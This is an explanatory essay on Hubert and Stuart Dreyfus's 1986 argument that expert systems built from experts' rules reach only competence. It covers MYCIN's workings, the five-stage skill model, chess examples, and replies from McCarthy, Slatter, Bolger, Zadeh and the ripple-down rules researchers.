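# Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's "Why Expert Systems Do Not Exhibit Expertise" (1986)

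## Expert systems in the mid-1980s and the Dreyfuses' article

*Why Expert Systems Do Not Exhibit Expertise* is a five-page article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher (someone who builds mathematical models of decisions). It appeared in June 1986 in the second issue of *IEEE Expert*, an engineering magazine. An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying stored facts and if-then rules, which its builders usually get from human experts. The brothers held that such a program would never match the people its rules came from. In an earlier magazine essay, *Mindless Machines*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984) argued that experts do not work by rules and, when pressed for some, recite the ones they used as beginners, so a computer running those rules can beat a beginner but not the expert.

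By then companies were using these programs. In *Expert Systems*, a survey of the technology for NASA, Buchanan listed one that an insurer used to assess the risk of large commercial clients, one that an oil-services firm used to interpret borehole measurements, and one that helped to manage apple orchards. He noted that most of them worked as "intelligent assistants" and did not replace the specialist. The press promised more, and *Business Week* and *Newsweek* had both run cover stories on expert systems by the time the Dreyfuses wrote *Mindless Machines*.

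### From a patient's data to a conclusion

The standard example of an expert system was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford wrote in the 1970s to advise physicians on which organism was probably causing a bacterial infection and which drug to give. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, its builders define an expert system as an AI program designed to provide expert-level solutions to complex problems, to be understandable, and to accommodate new knowledge easily. The Dreyfuses deny in their title that such programs achieve the expert-level performance this definition calls for.

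MYCIN had two main parts, a knowledge base of facts and rules about infections and an inference engine that drew conclusions from them. The inference engine contained no medical knowledge, so a programmer could add a rule about penicillin without changing it. Most of the rules were heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that usually help but are not guaranteed to work. MYCIN's builders explain the word with the example of a safe that has three dials. Trying every combination will eventually open it. Listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic that is much faster but may fail.

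Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints a typical rule, number 36, in full. Under this rule, if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test that sorts bacteria into two groups), is shaped like a rod, and grows without oxygen, then there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it is bacteroides, a kind of bacterium common in the gut.

Suppose a laboratory has grown an unknown organism from a patient's blood. The program's goal is to find a value for "identity of the organism". The inference engine retrieves every rule whose conclusion bears on identity, including rule 36, and checks their conditions. If the knowledge base has no value for the stain, the engine looks for other rules that could supply one. If those fail, it prints a question for the physician, and if the physician has no answer, it skips the rule. Programmers call this backward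 chaining because the search runs from the desired conclusion back to the data.

Each fact carries a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Say the laboratory is sure of the stain and the shape, so both get 1.0, but the physician is only fairly confident that the organism grows without oxygen and enters 0.8. The program takes the lowest of the three values and multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

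min(1.0, 1.0, 0.8) × 0.6 = 0.48

It then stores "bacteroides, 0.48" as a hypothesis about this organism. If a second rule independently supports bacteroides with a strength of, for instance, 0.4, the combined figure is 0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48), or about 0.69. More supporting evidence moves the figure towards 1 but never past it. These numbers are not ordinary probabilities, because the figures for competing hypotheses can add up to more than 1. In one sample session, van Melle shows E. coli at 0.74 and bacteroides at 0.7 for the same organism.

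Other rules then use this conclusion. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives rule 60, which starts from bacteroides and produces a ranked list of drugs, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at 0.99 and erythromycin at 0.57. Changing one answer changes which rules apply. For example, a gram-negative rod that needs oxygen fails rule 36 but can satisfy rule 37, which points to a different family of bacteria with a strength of 0.8.

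This chain is easy to follow, and a physician could type "WHY" at any question to see the rule that had prompted it. But the program could use only information that somebody had defined as a named item with a permitted range of values. In 1975 there were 65 of these "clinical parameters". Shortliffe remarks that they would describe a patient completely if they covered everything clinically relevant, which he calls "a dubious assumption at present". Some questions also required trained judgment from the physician at the keyboard, such as whether the patient was a "compromised host" or where the infection had probably entered the body.

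### What a knowledge engineer did

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who became the best-known advocate of expert systems, coined the term "knowledge engineering" for the work of putting an expert's knowledge into a program. A knowledge engineer questions the expert and turns the answers into rules that a program can apply.

MYCIN's experts were mainly two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. They stated rules at meetings, and Shortliffe quickly produced a running prototype in which they could see the consequences of their rules. The physicians would say that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it, rather than give a number, and the builders used numerical certainty factors to represent such phrases in a program. Ordinarily, the physician supplied a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer rewrote it in LISP, the language used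 for most AI work at the time.

Van Melle acknowledges that putting medical knowledge into decision rules was awkward. The team wanted a simple format, and medical decisions did not always fit it. Backward chaining confused experts who were new to the system, though Van Melle writes that they "soon learn to structure their knowledge appropriately". Some even felt that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent. A builder of expert systems could take this to mean that the format helps experts see what they know, but someone with the Dreyfuses' suspicions could equally conclude that experts were learning to describe their work in the only form the program could use.

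Building a knowledge base was slow. Buchanan's *Research on Expert Systems* (1981) cites an estimate by the British AI researcher Donald Michie that one knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, once people had found and corrected the errors. MYCIN started with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978. A specialist and several colleagues had spent more than ten years on Internist, a program for diagnosis across internal medicine, and it covered about 30 percent of the field.

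The builders did not expect experts to simply dictate their knowledge. Buchanan says in the NASA survey that it is nearly impossible for an expert to state a complete and consistent set of heuristics at one sitting. He concludes that rules should be easy to add, change and remove, so that builders can keep revising them.

### "Compiled" knowledge

In *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck (1983) offered a reason why it should help to keep going. They urged the United States to compete with Japan's plan for a new generation of reasoning computers. The Dreyfuses pointed out that Feigenbaum had an interest in the outcome, because he had co-founded Teknowledge, a company that sold knowledge engineering. He also had results from DENDRAL, a program he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had started in the 1960s to work out the structure of organic molecules from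 laboratory measurements. Its success with specialised knowledge led to MYCIN.

The Dreyfuses quote the book's account of the premise at some length. According to the book, a field has both textbook facts and heuristic knowledge, "the knowledge of good practice and good judgment". Experts "build up a repertory of working rules of thumb", which, together with book knowledge, makes them experts. The programmer's task is to "mine those jewels of knowledge out of their heads one by one". This rests on Feigenbaum's general view that nearly all the thinking professionals do is reasoning, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus also quote in a later revision of *From Socrates to Expert Systems*. If that view is right, a computer ought to be good at that kind of thinking.

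Experts often cannot say what their rules are. Feigenbaum and McCorduck respond to this difficulty with the example of tying shoelaces. A child learning to do it has to think hard about each step, but after years of practice the knowledge is "compiled", and "it no longer needs our conscious attention". The term comes from programming, where a compiler translates a program from a language people can read into machine instructions that do the same job but that hardly anyone could understand by reading them. On this view, experts must still be following the rules, since they could not otherwise perform the task, but they no longer have them in a form they can state.

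This defends the premise against the objection that experts cannot state their rules, because compiling the rules would make them inaccessible. It also means the knowledge engineer has rules to recover. But people who tie their shoelaces without thinking were once taught the steps aloud, so they had explicit rules to lose access to. The heuristics that are supposed to separate experts from well-read beginners come from years of practice, and much of that knowledge is in no textbook. It isn't obvious that experts ever held those heuristics as explicit rules, and if they didn't, calling their knowledge "compiled" doesn't explain it.

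Feigenbaum and McCorduck also report that when a knowledge engineer suggests a rule the expert seems to be following, the expert tends to agree and then take it back. The expert says that the rule is true, but that anyone who has seen enough patients, rocks, or chip designs sees that it isn't true after all. "At this point," they write, "knowledge threatens to become ten thousand special cases."

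A programmer can handle an exception in a rule-based program by adding a condition or another rule, and MYCIN grew largely in that way. This method depends on the exceptions running out. Feigenbaum and McCorduck saw the ten thousand cases as a danger to the work, which patient questioning would have to get past. The Dreyfuses took the phrase as a correct description of what an expert has. In *Mindless Machines* they say that the expert is doing just what Feigenbaum and McCorduck feared, "recognizing thousands of special cases". Both sides agree that experts perform fluently, explain themselves poorly and give endless exceptions, but they disagree about whether rules underlie the performance.

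The brothers often traced this dispute back to Plato. In *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks a religious expert for the standard he uses to recognise pious acts, and the expert gives examples instead. Plato later suggested that experts had once known the principles but had forgotten them, and that a philosopher could help them remember. The Dreyfuses saw compiled knowledge as the same theory expressed in computing terms.

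### The brothers and their publications

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at Berkeley and had been arguing with AI researchers for two decades. He wrote his first attack, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1964 for the RAND Corporation, which released it over the objections of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. His book *What Computers Can't Do* followed in 1972. Stuart Dreyfus, by contrast, was a professor of operations research at the same university and came from a field that builds formal models.

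Stuart Dreyfus (1981) developed the argument in a report to that profession, *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding*, which considers the mathematical models that analysts build for business managers. His colleagues believed that a model simplifies what an experienced manager understands, and that computing power more than makes up for the simplification. He answered that the model represents a beginner's understanding of the situation, which people leave behind as they gain experience, and does not resemble the expert's understanding at all. He still saw a use for models in routine operations, where they free skilled people for harder problems.

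The report also contains the five-stage account of how adults move from novice to expert, which the brothers had worked out together while researching, for the US Air Force, how pilots learn to fly. Unusually, Dreyfus took his evidence from careful descriptions of people learning real skills, and told readers to accept his conclusions only if the descriptions matched their own experience. He dismissed laboratory experiments with unfamiliar tasks as irrelevant. He took it as an axiom that experienced managers are better than new ones, and admitted that his conclusions would not stand if the experienced managers were merely luckier. He did propose one test, a comparison of professional poker players with formal models of the game.

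*Mindless Machines*, published in the November/December 1984 issue of *The Sciences* with the subtitle "Computers Don't Think Like Experts, and Never Will", applied the argument to expert systems. It makes two claims, one much broader than the other. The broader claim is that expertise rests, for the most part, on something peculiar to human beings, which "can never be mimicked by a machine". The narrower one is that "no program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts". Someone could accept the narrower claim, which concerns a single method of building programs, and still expect a machine built in another way to do better. The broader claim rules out all machines, and the argument about beginners' rules does not come close to supporting it. The essay also states the narrower claim in two slightly different ways. A program that will never "surpass" its experts might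 still equal them, but elsewhere the brothers write that expert systems are "never as good as experts".

The brothers also changed how they used chess in their argument. In 1981 Stuart granted that programs played quite well by brute-force calculation, but said this gave no reason for optimism about messier fields, because a chess position consists entirely of objective facts. In 1984 the brothers cited a human master's win over a leading chess program as evidence for their side. If success at chess is weak evidence about expertise in business or medicine, it is hard to see why failure should be stronger evidence.

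Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1986) presented their argument to philosophers of technology in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*. In the abstract, they attribute the limits of expert systems to a failure to recognise "the real character of expert understanding" and say that a review of particular programs confirms this. They kept revising the essay into the late 1990s.

Stuart had meanwhile taken the dispute to AI researchers at their main international conference in 1985. He sat on the panel *Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go?* (Winograd, Davis and colleagues, 1985) with Terry Winograd, Brian Cantwell Smith and Randall Davis, who had worked on the expert system MYCIN.

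Most of the remaining texts date from 1986. The *IEEE Expert* article (volume 1, issue 2, pages 86 to 90) presented the thesis to engineers. The brothers also published "Competent Systems", named for their term for what the programs could become, and a chapter, "Why Skills Cannot Be Represented by Rules". The book-length version was *Mind over Machine*, published by the Free Press. According to the introduction to an *Interview with Hubert Dreyfus* (1996), the book grew out of the brothers' studies of skill.

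## Why rules taken from experts should yield only competence

The brothers base their prediction about expert systems on their account of how adults learn a skill. They first described it for the Air Force in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), with examples from flying, chess and foreign languages. They revised the stages for *Mind over Machine*, and Stuart Dreyfus's *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004) summarises that version. The model applies to adults who learn from a teacher or a manual, not to children who learn by trial and error.

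The brothers held that a learner starts with abstract rules and ends up with particular cases. They thought the usual view, that a learner starts with particular cases and gradually works out more and more sophisticated rules, had the order backwards.

### Five stages of learning to drive and play chess

A novice works with context-free features, facts that someone can identify without experience of the field. The learner driver reads the speedometer and applies a rule, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour or, in *Mindless Machines*, staying two hundred feet behind the car ahead at twenty-five. The novice chess player learns a value for each type of piece, wherever it stands on the board, and a rule for exchanging pieces. Both decide by applying the rule to the facts, and the results are poor. A car will stall, for example, if the driver shifts too early on a hill or with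 a heavy load.

An advanced beginner has met enough real cases to notice situational aspects as well, which people learn to recognise from examples. The sound of a straining engine is one, and a weakened king's side in chess is another. A teacher can point to several weakened king's sides but can't give a definition that works in every position. The learner still decides by following instructions, but some now mention these aspects, such as "attack a weakened king's side". Hubert Dreyfus, in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, calls these instructions maxims, because only someone who already understands the field a little can follow them.

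With more experience, the learner notices far too much. The competent performer copes by choosing a plan, which determines what matters and what to ignore. A competent driver leaving a freeway considers the speed, the road surface and how urgent the trip is, concludes that the car is going too fast, and then decides whether to ease off the accelerator or brake. A competent chess player, whom the brothers place in Class A, a strong amateur grade, decides to attack the enemy king and then looks mainly at the pieces defending it, accepting weaknesses and losses elsewhere. Nobody can give the learner a list of which plan suits which situation, because there are more situations than anyone can name. Competent performers therefore choose without being sure, and feel responsible for what happens.

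The brothers believe that this feeling of responsibility moves people beyond competence. They cite Patricia Benner's study of student nurses, in which trainees who did not stay emotionally involved stopped improving and eventually burned out. Their own example is a driver who nearly causes an accident while overtaking. They expect a driver who responds by tightening the rule for safe overtaking to remain merely competent. They think a driver who lets the fright sink in, without analysing it, has a better chance of becoming an expert.

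Proficient performers see at once what they need to achieve, but still have to work out how. On a wet curve, the proficient driver feels that the car is going too fast and then decides between the brake and the accelerator. The brothers rank chess masters as proficient. A master recognises the kind of position and knows that it calls for an attack, then calculates how to carry it out. There are far more ways of responding to a situation than of seeing it, so responses take longer to learn and the goal comes to mind before the action.

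The expert also sees what to do. An expert driver lifts a foot off the accelerator without deciding to, and an international master or grandmaster has "a compelling sense of the issue and the best move". The Dreyfuses explain this by holistic recognition, which means seeing a whole situation as similar to earlier ones without first breaking it into features. With experience, the expert's brain divides situations that call for the same plan into smaller groups, each with its own response. They cite estimates that a top chess player can distinguish 50,000 to 100,000 types of position.

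Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, add that an experienced performer who meets something new may go back to working like a beginner. The Dreyfus brothers thought a knowledge engineer's questions have the same effect.

### From the interview to the program

Their argument about expert systems has four steps:

1. In a familiar situation, experts respond to its similarity to thousands of earlier ones, and they do not apply rules.
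2. When a knowledge engineer asks for rules, the experts have to recall the ones they learned as students.
3. A computer applies those rules faster and more accurately than a beginner can, so the program becomes competent.
4. Adding more rules does not close the remaining gap, because nobody has put the experts' finer distinctions into words.

According to Feigenbaum's theory of compiled knowledge, experts use rules they no longer remember. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue the reverse in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, saying that an expert who is questioned "is forced to remember rules he no longer uses".

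The Dreyfuses cite a well-known reasoning puzzle to show that familiar situations matter. Subjects had to say which of four items they needed to turn over to test whether an if-then rule held. When the items were envelopes and the rule was about stamps on sealed letters, 22 of 24 people got it right. When the items carried arbitrary symbols, only 7 of the same 24 did, although the logic was identical. This is good evidence that people rely on everyday experience, but the subjects were not experts and the task still required them to apply a rule.

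Dreyfus and Dreyfus's best evidence about what experts do under questioning comes from a study of judges. By their account, judges in a laboratory set bail and passed sentence according to published guidelines. In court, where they did not know anyone was studying them, the same judges relied heavily on recommendations from attorneys and probation officers. An engineer who tested them in an office would therefore have collected the official rules and missed the real practice. But the real practice sounds easy to describe. Someone who watched the court could write down "follow the probation officer's recommendation", and that rule might predict the sentences rather well. The study suggests that experts are unreliable witnesses to their own methods, but it does not show that the methods can't be put into rules.

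Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, add a reason why interviews might work for beginners and fail for experts. Novices can usually say accurately what they would do in a situation if it is described in the terms their teachers gave them. With practised everyday skills, such as holding a conversation or hammering in a nail, people's answers are unreliable and change with the wording of the description. Dreyfus and Dreyfus place professionals such as surgeons and business managers somewhere between the two, which leaves open how reliable their answers would be.

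A computer can use a beginner's rules to perform better than a beginner, partly because beginners apply the rules badly. Novice chess players are slow because they try to keep all the features and rules in mind at once. A computer doesn't forget rules or make arithmetic mistakes, and it can hold more facts than any student. MYCIN's backward chaining also resembles how a competent performer reasons from a plan.

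Stuart Dreyfus qualified this claim on the 1985 conference panel, saying that even competent performance requires a human user to supply the situational aspects. A competent person uses these aspects all the time, but people learn them from examples, which a program with only rules hasn't been given. MYCIN relied on physicians for such judgments, so they supplied some of its competence. Rousse and Dreyfus point out that even novices bring abilities that no instructor teaches them. A learner driver, for example, can tell a truck from a motorcycle without being given a rule.

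### The exchange rule and a queen sacrifice

Chess illustrates the trouble with exceptions to rules. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and the queen as 9. The novice's rule is to exchange pieces whenever the captured ones are worth more than the lost ones. Hubert Dreyfus remarks that a player who always follows this rule is sure to fall for a sacrifice, in which the opponent gives up valuable pieces for a tactical advantage.

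In Légal's mate, a trap named after an eighteenth-century French player, a black bishop attacks the white queen a few moves into the game, and only a white knight stands between them. White moves the knight to capture a pawn. By the piece values this is a blunder, since White has gained 1 point and exposed 9. If Black goes by the same values, Black will take the queen. White's bishop then captures another pawn and gives check, the black king has only one square to go to, and White's other knight delivers checkmate. White has won the game despite losing 9 points and capturing only 2. A master who knows the pattern sees it at a glance.

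A programmer could add an exception that permits the loss of the queen when the bishop and two knights can force mate in this way. But if Black has a knight that can capture the white knight after it takes the pawn, Black can do that instead of taking the queen, and White has lost a knight for a pawn. The exception therefore needs its own exception, which fails in turn if the black bishop has gone one square further back along its diagonal, where Black's knight no longer protects it. The white queen can then take the bishop, and with correct play White comes out a pawn ahead.

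According to the brothers, an expert has learned to see these as different situations and does not go through a list of conditions. The example has a weakness, though, because a computer can find the mate by looking three moves ahead, without the list or the expert's perception. Stuart Dreyfus had already distinguished chess from business on such grounds. A manager deciding whether to build a factory cannot check a rule's advice this way, and the exceptions may be just as numerous. The sacrifice illustrates what happens to a program that has only rules of thumb, the kind the brothers were attacking.

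### Fast chess and slow reflection

The brothers say that excellent chess players can take five to ten seconds a move without playing much worse, though this leaves hardly any time for analysis. Stuart Dreyfus tried to remove even that time by having Julio Kaplan, an international master, add up numbers he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan's opponent was slightly weaker but still of master strength. Kaplan "more than held his own" over a series of games, and Stuart Dreyfus describes his play as fluid and coordinated. He compares Kaplan to a politician in a receiving line who could recognise thousands of faces while doing sums.

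Kaplan's games are weak evidence as an experiment. There was one subject, and Dreyfus's summary gives no scores, no number of games, and no comparison with Kaplan's play at the same speed without the adding. Adding numbers may also leave free whatever part of the mind works out chess moves. Even one case counts against the idea that strong chess always takes a player's full conscious attention, but Feigenbaum did not hold that idea. If an expert's rules are compiled and run without attention, Kaplan could have been using them while he added. Both theories predict the same result, so the demonstration doesn't support one over the other.

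The brothers accepted that experts sometimes stop to think. In *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, Stuart Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) complain that a critic had read the brothers as denying this. They quote the sentence from *Mind over Machine* that says experts act without deliberating "when things are proceeding normally". The book also has a section on "deliberative rationality", the reflection that experts do when they are unsure and have time. The brothers contrast it with "calculative rationality", in which novices, advanced beginners and competent performers apply their rules and try to improve them.

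When experts deliberate, they examine their own first impression. Dreyfus and Dreyfus give the example of tunnel vision, in which one reasonable reading of an event influences the reading of the next. After several events, a person's view of the situation may be far from the one that another reasonable start would have produced. To guard against this, experts try to see the situation from other angles and ask colleagues who may disagree. Dreyfus and Dreyfus believe that if experts instead asked themselves what rules they use to choose their goals, they would fall back to the competent level.

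Chess players do calculate, and the brothers describe this as putting "calculation in the service of intuition". The master works through a sequence of moves to a new position, then judges that position by recognition. Dreyfus and Rousse also cite Stuart's earlier remark that strong masters perform at expert level with ten seconds a move, which he took to show that the calculations are not crucial. Psychologists have disputed how much chess skill depends on recognition. If the brothers are right, a knowledge engineer who records an expert thinking aloud about a hard case will get the steps of the reasoning but not the judgments it starts from and ends in.

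### Two meanings of "competent"

The first step of the argument, that experts do not apply rules, is hard to establish. In 1980 Dreyfus and Dreyfus conceded that they had no argument in principle against the idea that the brain stores what it learns as abstract rules, though they saw "not a shred of experimental evidence" that it does. In 1992 they called the unconscious-rules view "exceedingly implausible, although it is not provably mistaken", partly because even the most complicated expert systems had failed to reach expert level. That is a fair reason to doubt that experts use rules, but the argument is also meant to explain those failures, so relying on them makes it less of an independent prediction.

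The prediction could hold even if experts do follow compiled rules. If they could report only the rules they learned as students, a program built from interviews would still fall short of them. The prediction does require that interviews yield only those student rules and that nobody can find the missing ones in some other way.

Another problem with the conclusion that expert systems are "at best competent" is that the brothers use "competent" in two ways. In the five-stage model it describes a way of deciding, in which a person chooses a plan and reasons from it. Applied to programs, it describes how well they perform. A program that infers from rules can never be proficient or expert in the first sense, however good its answers are, because those stages require recognition in place of reasoning. To that extent the conclusion is true by definition, but only comparing the program's answers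 with an expert's can show whether they are worse. The word's place in the model had also changed since the 1980 version, where "competence" was the second stage, in which the learner recognises aspects and follows guidelines, and "mastery" was the highest.

In *Mindless Machines*, the Dreyfus brothers report that the chess program Cray Blitz had won the world computer championship with "a master-level score". They rank masters as proficient, one stage above competent, but the program reached that level by calculating. It relied more on search than on rules from experts, so it doesn't refute their claim about expert systems, but it does show that a machine's way of deciding doesn't determine its level of play. The brothers agree that speed and memory raise a program above the beginners whose rules it uses, but their account of human learning doesn't determine how far. A program might reach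 only competence in one field and surpass the specialists in another.

The Dreyfuses also limited their argument to skills in which people pass from reasoning to recognition as they gain experience. In 1981 Stuart Dreyfus left objectively defined problems to systematic analysis. His example was blending petroleum, where the physical constraints are clear and there is a definite cost to reduce. By 1992 the brothers were claiming that expert systems fell short "in domains where quality of performance can be verified", which excludes fields where nobody can tell a good decision from a lucky one. They also accepted that experts reason much as beginners do in unfamiliar situations. If a job consists mostly of unfamiliar cases, or if its practitioners never get past reasoning, a rule-based program could equal the best of them without contradicting the argument.

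## Replies from system builders and psychologists

The article seems to have drawn no letter or direct reply in *IEEE Expert*. Most people who disagreed with the brothers were answering their other writings, or working on the same problem without mentioning them. In the mid-1980s few builders of expert systems felt much need to reply. Companies were buying the programs, and many in the field took this as proof that the critics had been wrong. Gaines (2000) recalls in *Knowledge Science and Technology* that the 1985 conference in Los Angeles, where Stuart Dreyfus sat on the panel, drew more than 7,500 people and had "the atmosphere of a rock concert".

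### Rules that experts cannot observe

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, sent the brothers a short note, *Reply to Dreyfus's* (McCarthy, 1986), in April 1986, two months before the article came out. He quotes a passage in which they say that people see directly that two patterns are alike. A computer, by contrast, has to describe each pattern by its features and then check whether the features match. McCarthy objected that people can observe very little of what their own brains do. If they don't notice any smaller steps when they recognise a similarity, that "doesn't prove that there aren't any". For example, someone who recognises a friend's voice on the telephone isn't aware of comparing frequencies, yet the inner ear separates sounds by frequency before the brain processes them.

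McCarthy claimed only that experts might take steps they can't observe, and he allowed that some of these steps might not be logical inference. This is a sound objection to anyone who argues that experts have no rules because they aren't aware of any, but the Dreyfus brothers had already conceded the point. It doesn't show that experts do follow hidden rules, as the knowledge engineers believed. It also doesn't much help someone building a program from interviews, since experts can't report such steps.

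McCarthy also complained that the brothers never said what this ability to recognise similarity was. They had hinted at something like a hologram, which can be used to compare whole images at once. But McCarthy pointed out that recognising that two situations are alike also means recognising which of their parts correspond. According to Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition* (2009), the brothers suggested the hologram in the first edition of *Mind over Machine* and dropped it in the second in favour of neural networks, which learn from examples. By 1992 Hubert Dreyfus expected neural networks to fail as well. The brothers could be right about what experts do without knowing how the brain does it, but not knowing makes it hard to say what a machine could never copy.

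The rest of the note concerns common sense. The brothers had suggested that there might be no theory of how liquids and solids behave that is simpler than the list of typical cases a child builds up over years of play. McCarthy agreed that nobody had solved the problem of giving computers common sense, but said that this did not prove it unsolvable. Researchers had worked on the problem since the 1950s but did not formalize non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, until the late 1970s. For example, a program that concludes that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird withdraws the conclusion when told that Tweety is a penguin. McCarthy also wondered how a "typical" case differs from the general statements that make up a theory.

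Dreyfus and Dreyfus gave an answer of sorts in their 1992 essay, writing that common sense "has turned out not to be capturable in terms of rules and features". Further years of failure are a reason to expect a research programme to fail, but they are not the proof that McCarthy had asked for. The passage he quoted had said only that the problem "may be" insoluble.

### Programs that do not think like experts

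One could accept everything the brothers say about experts and still reject their prediction by arguing that a program doesn't have to work the way an expert does. Philip Slatter, who worked for a British computing company, considered this at length in a review from the later 1980s, *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design*. He uses "cognitive emulation" to mean designing a program to reason as the human expert does, not only to reach equally good answers. He says that the builders of MYCIN and DENDRAL had little or no such aim. He considers many typical features of expert systems, such as an unlimited working memory, implausible as models of expert thinking.

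Slatter saw several reasons not to copy how experts think. People forget things, and they handle negation and probability badly. Experts contradict their colleagues and sometimes themselves. A program that copied an expert's thinking faithfully would copy these weaknesses too, so it is hard to see how it could do better than the expert. And if a program has to combine the knowledge of several specialists, there is no single way of thinking to copy.

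Slatter also saw reasons to model programs on expert thinking. A program's knowledge comes from experts, so some resemblance is hard to avoid. In many fields the only way to check an answer is to ask whether an expert agrees with it. Physicians did not adopt MYCIN for daily use despite its technical success, and Slatter thought users might more readily accept a program whose reasoning they could follow. He concluded that designers should copy experts selectively. He doubted that argument alone would ever settle whether a computer could fully model expert thinking.

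Slatter and the Dreyfuses agree that expert systems don't think like experts. The Dreyfuses' narrower claim is that if a program is given a beginner's rules, remembering them perfectly doesn't supply what the beginner lacked. A program that works differently from the expert needs either another source of knowledge or a task where consistency matters more than seeing the situation well.

Tasks of the second kind do exist. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, reviews studies of what psychologists call bootstrap models. To build one, a researcher records many of an expert's judgments and the facts the expert had for each, then fits a formula that weights those facts to reproduce the judgments. The formula usually does better than the expert on new cases because, unlike the expert, it uses the same weights every time.

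A formula extracted from experts surpasses them, which is close to a counterexample to the narrower claim. The brothers could reply that they were attacking a different method, since the researcher took the formula from the experts' decisions and not from anything the experts said. They could also question how much expertise the experts had. The formulas often win by only a little, typically in clinical diagnosis, and Bolger cites a review of more than fifty comparisons in which graduate students judged as accurately as clinical psychologists with years of practice. If experience teaches people almost nothing in a field, the five-stage model doesn't apply to it.

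Bolger also describes a case where people predict better than a formula. A formula may predict someone's movements quite well from their habits, but it will be wrong on the day they break a leg, when any human observer would adjust the prediction. Some studies of loan officers suggest that people are good at spotting such rare but decisive facts.

The brothers had considered fields where a machine's strengths might be enough. In *Mindless Machines*, they say chess seemed for a time to be one, because grandmasters appeared to rely so much on reason and memory that a powerful computer could do the same job. They had since changed their minds about chess, but a claim about most expertise does not identify the exceptions.

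### Programs that make mistakes

At the 1985 panel, Randall Davis defended expert systems on more practical grounds, arguing that a fallible program can still be useful. This is obviously right, and the Dreyfuses did not need to deny it, since Stuart saw a use for formal models in routine work. A hospital with no specialist on duty at night might do much better with a merely competent program than with nothing. Davis's point counts against anyone who thinks the brothers showed that expert systems are worthless, but it does not affect their comparison of these systems with human experts.

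The usefulness of a fallible program depends largely on whether anyone can tell when it is failing. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), who built expert systems themselves, admitted in *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* that programs like MYCIN often contain no statement of where their knowledge stops applying. But errors in the rules may never matter. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, a later paper on knowledge engineering, reports that Preece and Shinghal examined five expert systems in actual use and found numerous logical faults in each. The programs worked anyway, apparently because everyday cases never reached the faulty parts.

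The nearest thing to a reply in *IEEE Expert* is a 1987 review of *Mind over Machine* by Lotfi Zadeh, the Berkeley computer scientist who invented fuzzy logic. Zadeh praised the critique and proposed, as a remedy, using variables whose values are words. In an ordinary rule for a learner driver, speed is a number, so the rule applies at ten miles an hour but not at nine. In Zadeh's rules, speed can be "low" or "fairly high", and a given speed can count as fairly high to some degree. Such rules are closer to how experts talk, and they don't switch on and off at arbitrary points. But someone still has to choose the variables and name their values. The Dreyfus brothers thought experts make thousands of distinctions that nobody has words for, and fuzzy values don't help with those.

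Koschmann (1987) published a six-page review of the Dreyfuses' book *Mind over Machine* in *Artificial Intelligence*, the main journal for AI researchers.

### Asking experts for less

Compton and Jansen (1990) described a related problem in *Diabetes expert systems*, though they were not replying to the Dreyfuses. From 1984 the Garvan Institute in Sydney used an expert system, Garvan ES1, to add comments to laboratory reports so that general practitioners could understand them. Keeping its rules up to date was a constant struggle. Compton and Jansen attributed this to the fact that experts "never report on how they reach a decision". Experts instead justify the decision. The justification is accurate for the case in front of them, but it changes with the context, and it goes wrong when a knowledge engineer turns it into a general rule.

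This would explain why Feigenbaum's experts kept agreeing to a rule and then taking it back. The rule had been fine for the patient they had in mind. MYCIN's builders ran into a related problem when they tried to use its rules to teach medical students. The rules led to sensible conclusions, but the teaching program couldn't justify the rules because nobody had recorded how the conditions in each one fitted together.

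Compton and Jansen's solution was a method called ripple-down rules, in which the expert reviews real cases as they come in and corrects the program when it is wrong. To make a correction, the expert gives the right answer and picks a feature that distinguishes this case from the earlier one that led to the mistaken rule.

Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, explains the method with animals. Suppose the program has two rules so far. Rule 1 came from a frog and rule 2 from a leopard, and the program has kept both cases. Now someone enters an animal that croaks and has black spots and short back legs. Rule 1 applies, so the answer is "frog", and the program never gets to rule 2. The expert says that it's a toad. The program lists the differences between this animal and the stored frog, and the expert chooses one, say the short back legs. The rules now look like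 this:

- Rule 1: if it croaks, it is a frog.
  - Rule 3, an exception to rule 1: if it also has short back legs, it is a toad.
- Rule 2, tried only if it does not croak: if it has black spots, it is a leopard.

Rule 1 is unchanged, the program still classifies the stored frog as a frog, and the leopard never reaches rule 3. The expert could equally have chosen the black spots. That would have worked until somebody entered a spotted frog, and the expert would then have added an exception to the exception. The queen sacrifice in chess produced the same kind of nesting, which seemed a reason to give up on rules, but this program grows by adding such exceptions.

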